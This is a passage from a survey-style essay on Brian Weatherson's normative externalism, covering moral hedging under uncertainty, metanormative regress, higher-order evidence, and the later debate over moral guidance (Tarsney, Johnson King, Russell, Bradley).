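Tarsney does not find it unreasonable for Bob to visit the gallery occasionally. He also thinks the example is biased, because few readers believe that looking joylessly at paintings makes a life go better, and so it is hard to imagine that Bob has good reason to take the idea seriously.

Tarsney offers a different case, based on psychologists' distinction between how good people feel from moment to moment and how satisfied they are with their lives. The two can differ. For example, people may remember a painful experience that tapers off slowly as less unpleasant than one that was shorter and milder but ended abruptly. Suppose someone believes, correctly, that only moment-to-moment feelings matter, but is not certain. Tarsney thinks they could reasonably give up a little pleasure for experiences that they will remember as more satisfying. This case is fairer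 to hedging than Bob's, but it doesn't fully isolate hedging either, since most people want to be satisfied with their lives anyway.

Tarsney admits that one of his examples is biased in the other direction. In it, a newly elected world dictator is equally divided between the view that average pleasure is what matters and the view that average human excellence is. One social plan would produce 100 units of pleasure per person and no excellence, another would do the reverse, and a third would produce 95 units of each. The dictator knows that the third plan is not the best on either view, but it seems the reasonable choice, like drug C in Jill's case. However, many readers will like the third society for its own sake, so Tarsney allows them to discount the example.

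Sepielli thinks the best evidence for his view is that we sometimes ought to think more about a moral question just because the answer is uncertain. Weatherson agrees that moral reflection is a good practice, but describes it as organizing and reconciling the things we already value, not as a search for goodness as such. Hedden says the true moral theory will often favor more reflection, because reflection tends to bring people closer to the truth.

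Sepielli objects that Weatherson's account explains, at most, why mistaken people should think again. He draws an analogy with researchers who disagree about the health effects of DHA, a fatty acid. Even those who happen to be right have a reason to do more research, because nobody has established the answer. He thinks the same is true of the ethics of war. The objection also applies to Hedden's point about the true theory, though Hedden can add that everyone has epistemic reasons to investigate important questions. The remaining dispute is whether those reasons can explain why someone should spend an afternoon thinking about morality instead of doing something else.

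### The regress of rules

To show how doubts about morality lead to doubts about rules, Weatherson imagines a woman who divides her credence among three moral theories. She has four options. Option A is in fact right, but she thinks it is horrible. The scores for the other three options under each theory are as follows, with negative numbers for wrong acts.

| Option | Theory X (50%) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
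|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

Lockhart's advice, as Weatherson presents it, is to do what is most likely to be permissible, which is B. Sepielli's is to maximize expected value, which favors D. (Weatherson mistakenly gives D an expected value of −2, but this does not affect the ranking.) Lockhart's rule ranks D last, and Sepielli's ranks B last. The woman cannot decide between the rules, so she avoids both of those options and chooses C. In doing so she uses a third-order rule, which she could also doubt.

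Weatherson concludes that every theory must eventually rely on a standard for judging people that some of them sincerely reject. He would therefore rather use a standard about what is really valuable than a technical one about resolving uncertainty.

Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, develops the regress into a more formal argument. He considers someone with unlimited reasoning power but no special insight into morality. If every norm applied only to people who believed it, she would be permitted to act on a norm she doubted only if a higher norm specified how to allow for that doubt. But she should have some doubt about the norms at every level, because we have less evidence in ethics than in physics, and we cannot be certain even in physics. So it would never be rational for her to do anything. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one norm must apply to people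 whether or not they believe it.

The regress would be harmless if the answer stopped changing at some level. Tarsney discusses a proof by Trammell (2021) that it does, but the proof needs strong assumptions. One is that each rule gives an option a score between the highest and lowest scores it received at the level below. The rule of following the most probable theory does not do this, so anyone who takes that rule seriously has no guarantee that the answer will stop changing.

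In another response, Sepielli distinguishes conscious doubt from the kind we have about anything we wouldn't bet our lives on. He says he can play an A7 chord on guitar without stopping to wonder whether he has the strings right, and that people can act on moral rules in the same way. But he concedes that this explains only how people manage to act, not why doing so isn't reckless.

Tarsney also argues, more simply, that people can be wrong about what is rational. Suppose a rule of rationality applied only to people who were at least 50% confident in what it required. Someone who was 47% confident that she was required to do something could deduce that she certainly wasn't. This resembles Weatherson's objection to the crude rule about Martha's steak.

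These arguments show that some norm must apply regardless of what people believe about it, but this conclusion is weaker than Weatherson's normative externalism because the norm need not be a moral theory. Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle, roughly that it is rational to act as you believe you ought. He extends it to uncertain people by saying that they should maximize expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the objective reasons for it. This is similar to MITE, except that it applies even to people who reject it, so doubts about the principle do not call for a further rule.

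He stops there because he thinks rationality consists in responding properly to your beliefs about your reasons for acting. These include your beliefs about which moral theory is true but not your beliefs about which rule of rationality is correct, so the latter do not affect what it is rational for you to do.

Tarsney also argues against Weatherson's view that the regress stops at the true moral theory. If impartial utilitarianism is true, that view would require someone who is certain that they have most reason to favor their family to act against that certainty. Externalists may accept this, because the person is mistaken. Tarsney therefore relies more on Podgorski's case of the angel's box, where externalism seems to require Heloise to act against a certainty that is correct. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids this requirement.

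The case of the angel favors Tarsney over Weatherson, but the regress does not, since either norm would stop it. Tarsney's proposal also makes it harder to complain that externalists judge people by standards they don't share, because he does the same to anyone who sincerely rejects the enkratic principle. It weakens the appeal to symmetry too, because he treats doubt about morality like doubt about facts but treats doubt about rationality differently. He and Weatherson therefore disagree about where the symmetry ends.

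### What a hedger should do about externalism

In *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?*, Zoë Johnson King (2022) asks how a hedger should take into account the chance that externalism is true. Johnson King favors maximizing expected moral value and thinks the same rule should apply to doubts about the rule itself. But externalism evaluates an act by the true moral theory, and the hedger does not know which theory that is. She therefore has no number to enter for externalism and cannot calculate the act's overall score.

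A hedger could ignore externalism, as some philosophers ignore the possibility that nothing matters morally. But unlike that possibility, externalism implies that some acts are better than others, even if she cannot tell which. She could instead use a range between the lowest and highest scores the act gets on any theory she takes seriously. Johnson King shows that this can leave acts unranked. In one example, one act's overall score is between 7.14 and 7.34, and another's is between 7.13 and 7.705.

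Her solution, the repartitioning strategy, is to divide externalism into several possibilities, one for each moral theory. Suppose an act scores 10 on theory A, which the hedger thinks is 60% likely, and −20 on theory B, which she thinks is 40% likely. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. Now suppose she is 70% confident in maximizing expected value and 30% confident in externalism. She divides the 30% into an 18% chance that externalism and theory A are both true and a 12% chance that externalism and theory B are both true. The act's overall score is

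0.7 × (−2) + 0.18 × 10 + 0.12 × (−20) = −1.4 + 1.8 − 2.4 = −2.

If she becomes 90% confident in externalism, the calculation is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.54 × 10 + 0.36 × (−20), which is still −2. The probability-weighted average of the externalist possibilities is −2, the same as the value from maximizing expected value, so moving credence from one view to the other doesn't change the total. Johnson King concludes that people who maximize expected value can more or less ignore externalism.

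The calculation assumes that externalism is equally likely whichever moral theory is true. If the hedger instead thinks externalism could be true only if theory A is, then all of her 30% credence in externalism is credence that both are true, and the act scores 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 10 = 1.6. She should now prefer it to an alternative that scores 0 on both theories, although she would have rejected it before. Johnson King considers the assumption of equal likelihood reasonable, because the usual arguments about externalism do not depend on a particular moral theory, but she is not sure it holds. Externalism might, for instance, fit better with a theory that judges acts by their actual consequences than with one that judges them by expected consequences.

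Moving credence to externalism can still change an act's score if the credence comes from a rule other than maximizing expected value. If the hedger is 80% confident in maximizing expected value and 20% confident in following her favorite theory, the act scores 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 10 = 0.4. If she moves the 20% to externalism, the score falls to −2, as it would if she moved it to maximizing expected value.

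The strategy also leaves out part of what externalists believe. They hold that a person should follow the true moral theory even if she gives it no credence, but a theory with zero credence adds nothing to the sum. Johnson King replies that all decision theory ignores possibilities that a person has ruled out. But an externalist has no reason to accept the calculation, because it uses hedging to deal with doubts about hedging. The calculation also requires a common scale for moral theories. Johnson King assumes such a scale for the sake of argument, and Hedden denies that we have one.

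## Reviews and the dispute over guidance, 2019 to 2026

On 6 June 2019, about ten weeks after the book came out, the ANU School of Philosophy in Canberra hosted a workshop on it. The programme listed Weatherson alongside four speakers, Hannah Tierney, Neil Levy, Daniel Cohen and Brian Hedden, who were to discuss chapters of the book and then take questions. No public record of the talks seems to exist, so the published discussion begins with two reviews from 2020, Bruce Russell's in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in May and Claire Field's in the journal *Philosophy* in June.

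Field presents the book as separating two questions: what you ought to do or believe, and what you ought to believe about what you ought to do or believe. Weatherson thinks the answers are independent, so he sees no reason to avoid hypocrisy or incoherent beliefs as such.

Russell suggests that hypocrisy may still be a vice when people fail to live up to good principles. He compares it to breaking a promise. A promise to do something horrendous creates no duty, but it doesn't follow that promises never do. Weatherson argues in the book that whenever a hypocritical act seems wrong, something else about the act explains why. That seems to cover Russell's suggestion, since someone who breaks a good moral principle has already done wrong, whether or not they preached it. To answer this, Russell would need a case where the hypocritical act would have been fine if the person had not held the principle.

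### Doing the best you can

Russell's main objection to the ethical half of the book is that Weatherson's dilemma about Antoine leaves out an option. Weatherson asks whether rationality depends on what people think their evidence supports or on what it really supports. Russell's alternative is that people should do the best they can.

Russell finds the idea in the book itself, where Weatherson discusses René Descartes's letters to Princess Elizabeth. The good person in those letters makes a good-faith effort to do their best, and someone who does so resolutely has no cause for regret. (Russell points out that Descartes wrote "repent". A person may have nothing to repent of and still regret a disaster they could not have foreseen.) Russell doubts that Antoine made such an effort before deciding that someone should die over a prank, and he thinks Robespierre and the slave owners ignored what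 was in front of them. He can therefore condemn all three without requiring that people always get morality right.

Russell also uses the idea to explain when people are blameless. He proposes that people are excused if they do the best they can with the evidence they have, and should have, before deciding how to act. This would excuse men who called women "girls" before the middle of the twentieth century, and people who ate meat until fairly recently. It would even excuse an imagined Huckleberry Finn who carefully weighs what his parents, friends and teachers say against what he has learned from Jim, and then turns Jim in.

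Russell's proposal works well for careless fanatics but has more trouble with Max, Harman's thoughtful Mafia killer. If Max has done his best, Russell's principle excuses him. Russell might reply that nobody who really did their best could end up with Max's views, but then "doing your best" starts to mean "getting it right", which is Weatherson's standard. The two standards still differ, but less than Russell suggests.

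Russell's other example is Bonnie, whom Weatherson takes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. A virus has left Bonnie unable to see that other people's interests give her any reason to act. She steals a cab from a family who have been waiting a long time in the rain. Weatherson seems to think she is to blame. Russell asks us to imagine that Bonnie now sees ignoring other people as only a breach of etiquette, as most of us see eating peas with a spoon. He thinks this would make her blameless.

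Many readers will agree about Bonnie, but the virus makes the case hard to interpret. We may excuse her because she is ill and has lost an ability that other adults have, rather than because she is mistaken about morality. Max has no such illness, so an externalist could excuse Bonnie and still deny that moral ignorance excuses people in general.

Russell concludes that an act can be wrong without being at all blameworthy, which Weatherson denies. He allows that normative externalism could be true of wrongness, at least in an objective sense, and false of blame. That would be a large concession to Weatherson, because the dispute over hedging is mostly about what people should do. Russell also notes that a rule like "don't blame people who had good reason to accept a false principle" could be externalist, since it might hold regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

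### Milica and the screening principle

Russell uses one of Weatherson's own cases against the second half of the book. Milica has known Danail for years and has plenty of reason to trust him. He tells her that he saw a friend of theirs at the mall, and she believes him. Then she learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very unreliable at processing testimony. Russell thinks she should become less confident that Danail saw the friend, but Weatherson thinks she should not. If Russell is right, Change Evidentialism is false, because the drug has nothing to do with who was at the mall. Weatherson accepts that a single such case would refute the view.

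Weatherson first argues that the news about the drug does not undermine Milica's belief in either of the usual ways. It isn't evidence that the friend was somewhere else, and it doesn't show that Danail is unreliable, as catching him in a lie would. Milica still has a good reason for her belief, namely that Danail told her.

He also argues that his opponents need a false principle to explain why she should lose confidence. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) introduces the principle with an example about a detective. A suspect's fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they are evidence that she was at the crime scene. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime, the fingerprints make no further difference, so her presence "screens off" the fingerprints. In general, C screens off the support that B gives to A if B is evidence for A but, once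 we know C, learning whether B is true doesn't change how well supported A is.

Suppose a rational person judges that p on the basis of evidence E, and call the fact that she made this judgment J. Since she is rational, J is some evidence for p, and other people could reasonably treat it that way. But if she relied on both J and E, she would be counting the same evidence twice. The principle that Judgments Screen Evidence (JSE) avoids this by letting J take the place of E.

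Weatherson thinks JSE is what makes cases like Milica's seem convincing. Suppose someone knows that all Fs are Gs, and that a certain object is not both F and G. She correctly infers that it is not F. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs logical reasoning. The epistemologist David Christensen holds that she now has evidence against her conclusion. The facts she started with still guarantee that conclusion, but JSE would explain how the drug could weaken her case. According to JSE, she has only her judgement left to rely on, and the drug gives her reason to distrust it.

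But JSE leads to a regress. If J is now her evidence, she can make a new judgement based on J. By the same reasoning, the fact that she made this new judgement (J′) screens off J, a third judgement screens off J′, and so on until she has no evidence left.

One way out is to say that rational people make only judgements they would still endorse after learning that they had made them. Later judgements would then always agree with the first. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When his credence that a team will win is x, the credence he should have, given no other information, is

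y = x + sin(2πx)/50.

If he starts at 0.75, the formula gives 0.73. If he moves to 0.73, it gives about 0.71, and further corrections take him closer to 0.5. The formula leaves only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. But if he knows that the home team is much stronger, his credence that it will win should be high but below 1, so some rational judgements are not self-endorsing.

A defender of JSE could instead stop after one step and say that J screens off E but nothing screens off J. Weatherson sees no reason to stop there rather than at E. Suppose someone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. She also knows that she sometimes gets simple sums wrong, and that she greatly overestimates how often this happens. If she corrected for her mistakes but not for her exaggerated fear of them, she would end up doubting that there are four pieces of fruit. Weatherson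 thinks she should believe that there are four.

In the book, Weatherson reverses the principle, so that the reasons for a judgement screen off the judgement itself. According to Russell, he also argues that JSE could lead people to absurd conclusions, such as that a team will win more games than it plays.

Russell replies that one can say Milica should lose confidence without accepting JSE. If she discovers that Danail was lying, she has reason to doubt her conclusion because she knows that bad information went into her reasoning. If she discovers that she has taken the drug, she also has reason to doubt it, because she can't trust her reasoning even though the information that went into it was good. Russell calls discoveries like the one about the drug "dePeaters", with a capital P for "process".

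This answers the regress argument, because a reason to distrust a process need not replace the evidence that went into it, and so the series of judgements never starts. It is less clear what Russell should say about the logical case, where the facts the person knows guarantee that she is right.

Weatherson's 2009 paper also leaves some room for Russell's verdict. He says that we can use basic forms of inference without first showing that they are sound, though evidence against them can defeat them. He most carefully defends a belief that a person keeps after fairly weak evidence of error leaves her unsure whether she reasoned well. Milica's evidence looks stronger, since the drug makes most people very unreliable.

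A pair of hospital cases helps Weatherson more. Christensen imagines a doctor who learns that he has been awake for 36 hours, and says the doctor should lose confidence in his diagnosis and recheck it. Weatherson thinks the doctor may have to recheck it even without losing confidence, because doctors have a special duty to avoid harm and perhaps should not prescribe a drug unless they know that they know it is appropriate.

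He then describes Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for 12 hours. She knows that doctors at this stage of a shift are usually too cautious. Her patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a certain drug, but the drug could harm him, and further tests would settle the matter. If evidence about her reliability should change her confidence, it seems she should become more confident and skip the tests. Weatherson calls that a "horrible breach of good medical practice".

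Russell could answer that defeaters only lower confidence, and that learning you are probably too cautious is not a new reason to think a drug is safe. But he would then have to explain why evidence about our reliability should be able to lower our confidence but not raise it.

Like Russell, many epistemologists think that such evidence can rationally affect our beliefs about the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022). In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* (2025), Darren Bradley finds it highly plausible that people should lose confidence in such cases, but says that attempts to state precisely how this works have run into problems.

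### When equals disagree

Russell basically agrees with Weatherson about disagreement between "epistemic peers", people who seem equally well placed to judge a question. A popular view is that peers should give each other's opinions equal weight. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. One gets $42 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become about equally confident in the two answers.

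Weatherson supposes that the bill was $70. Half of that is $35, and 20% of $35 is $7, so the answer is $42. If JSE is false, the friend who got $42 still has this arithmetic as evidence, even if the two opinions cancel out. In the book, Weatherson proposes that people who disagree should pool their reasons instead of averaging their conclusions, and should ask why the other person holds a different view. A detective may find that a colleague probably knows something she doesn't.

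Russell accepts that the right response depends on the best explanation of the disagreement. But sometimes the best explanation is that you have made a mistake, and Russell's view of Milica suggests that you should then lose confidence even if your reasoning was in fact sound. Weatherson can't say that so easily, so he and Russell may agree about less than they seem to.

### Whether "do the right thing" is any guide

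In one case Weatherson discusses, Zania has to decide whether to play a prank on Vicky. If she refuses, pranksters will target Vicky anyway, along with 100 other people. Pranking Vicky would have the best consequences, but it might be wrong because it uses her merely as a means. According to Weatherson, Zania should do it if consequentialism is true and should not if the true theory forbids using people in this way, and "that's all there is to say about this case".

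Russell objects that this gives Zania no guidance. It reminds him of Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, in which a respected old man tells Mookie to always do the right thing. Later, Mookie has to decide whether to turn an angry mob against Sal's pizzeria and away from Sal and his two sons. He throws a trash can through the window, and the mob wrecks the pizzeria but leaves the three men unharmed. Russell thinks Mookie probably did the right thing, but that the old man's advice didn't help him.

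The objection is unfair in one respect, because externalists do not think that "do the right thing" is the whole of morality. If consequentialism is true, the correct instruction for Zania is to prank Vicky, which is specific, but she has no way to tell that it is correct. Russell wonders whether "do the best you can" also fails to guide people, and suggests that something more substantive might do better, such as a moral theory that recognizes several basic duties. That would not help Zania much either, because someone like her could still doubt such a theory, and Weatherson already holds one himself.

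Weatherson denies that guidance favors internalism. People can be unsure what their own principles require, and Weatherson thinks problems follow whether we say they should do what those principles really require or what they think the principles require. People can also be wrong about their own minds. For instance, someone who wants to maximize expected value may not know exactly how confident she is in each moral theory.

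Amia Srinivasan (2015) argues that no norm can be "perfectly action-guiding", however closely it is tied to our mental states. Her argument relies on Timothy Williamson's work on self-knowledge. Suppose someone is only just cold and believes she is cold. If she were very slightly warmer, she would not be cold but would still believe she was. Since her belief could so easily have been false, Williamson says it isn't knowledge. The toy norm "if you are cold, you ought to dance" applies to her, but she doesn't know that it does, so it can't guide her. Williamson thinks every mental state we are not bound to be in has borderline cases like this, so any norm that depends on one can sometimes fail to guide us.

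### Bradley's reply

Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, accepts all of this but still thinks guidance favors internalism. He takes Weatherson's reply to rest on Srinivasan's argument, which he thinks overlooks the possibility that every situation has some norm that can guide us in it, even if no single norm can guide us in all of them. Similarly, every mountain may have been climbed by someone even if no one person has climbed them all.

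Bradley thinks that when people can't tell whether a norm's condition holds, they can fall back on a norm with a less specific condition, which will often require less of them. Someone who is very cold knows that she is cold and can use the norm about being cold. Someone who is only just cold can't use that norm, but she may know that she isn't hot. She can then use a weaker norm, such as "if you are not hot, you may dance", which permits dancing but doesn't require it.

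Bradley then goes further and proposes one norm that can always guide people, which he calls the Uber-norm. Suppose that someone intends to make dinner, is on the borderline of feeling cold, and is plainly seeing something red. Bradley leaves out the intention, because it is not evidence, and the feeling of cold, because she can't tell whether she has it. What remains is her total accessible evidence, which is the experience of red. The Uber-norm is a very long list of instructions, one for each total body of accessible evidence that a person could have:

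If your total accessible evidence is C, you ought to do X; if it is D, you ought to do Y; and so on.

Everyone has some total body of accessible evidence, even an empty one, so one of the instructions always applies. Bradley thus avoids Williamson's argument, which concerns only conditions that a person might or might not be in.

Bradley responds to the objection that people won't always know which instruction applies to them. Someone may know that she is cold without knowing that this is all her evidence. He replies that she has to know only that she is cold, not that she knows it. People follow rules of grammar they couldn't state, and he thinks they can follow the Uber-norm in the same way, by responding reliably to what they know. He also mentions Huckleberry Finn, who may know the true moral rules implicitly and be guided by them in protecting Jim, even though he believes he is doing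 wrong.

Nick Hughes argues that guidance should play no role in choosing between epistemological theories, including internalism and externalism. If he is right, neither Srinivasan's argument nor Bradley's reply matters much to the second half of Weatherson's book. But his claim is about norms of belief, so it does not refute Russell's complaint about Zania.

### From feeling cold to moral doubt

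Weatherson does not seem to have published a reply to Russell's review or to Bradley. Bradley concentrates on norms of belief, though he thinks his arguments also apply to norms of action. They weaken Weatherson's answer on guidance because, although every internalist norm sometimes fails to guide people, another may be available whenever one fails.

But Zania's problem differs from that of someone who can't tell whether she is cold. Zania may know everything relevant about her own mind, including that she is torn between two moral theories, and still not know what someone in that position ought to do. The Uber-norm contains an instruction for her, but Bradley's argument doesn't determine what it is. It might be to hedge or, if consequentialism is true, to prank Vicky.

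Weatherson could accept the second version. He agrees that what people should do depends on their beliefs about the facts, as it does for Jill and her three drugs, and his view is compatible with the claim that all evidence is mental. He denies only that people's views about morality change which standards apply to them. The Uber-norm applies to everyone, including people who have never heard of it or reject it, so in that respect it resembles the standards he defends.

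Bradley's use of Huckleberry Finn makes his argument even harder to use against Weatherson. If Huck can be guided by moral rules that he consciously rejects, then correct moral principles can guide people who doubt them, and internalists lose some of the advantage they claimed. But Huck's feelings for Jim lead him to the right act, and someone like Zania may have no such feelings to follow.

Bradley's argument about guidance can still help a defender of hedging. Weatherson's point about self-knowledge is a problem for rules that require exact credences, such as maximizing expected value. A hedger who can't say whether her credence in a theory is 0.3 or 0.4 could instead use a rougher rule, such as avoiding an act she thinks might well be gravely wrong when a clearly safe alternative is available. She will usually know whether that rule applies to her, but she would still need a reason to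 think it is correct, which Bradley's argument does not provide.
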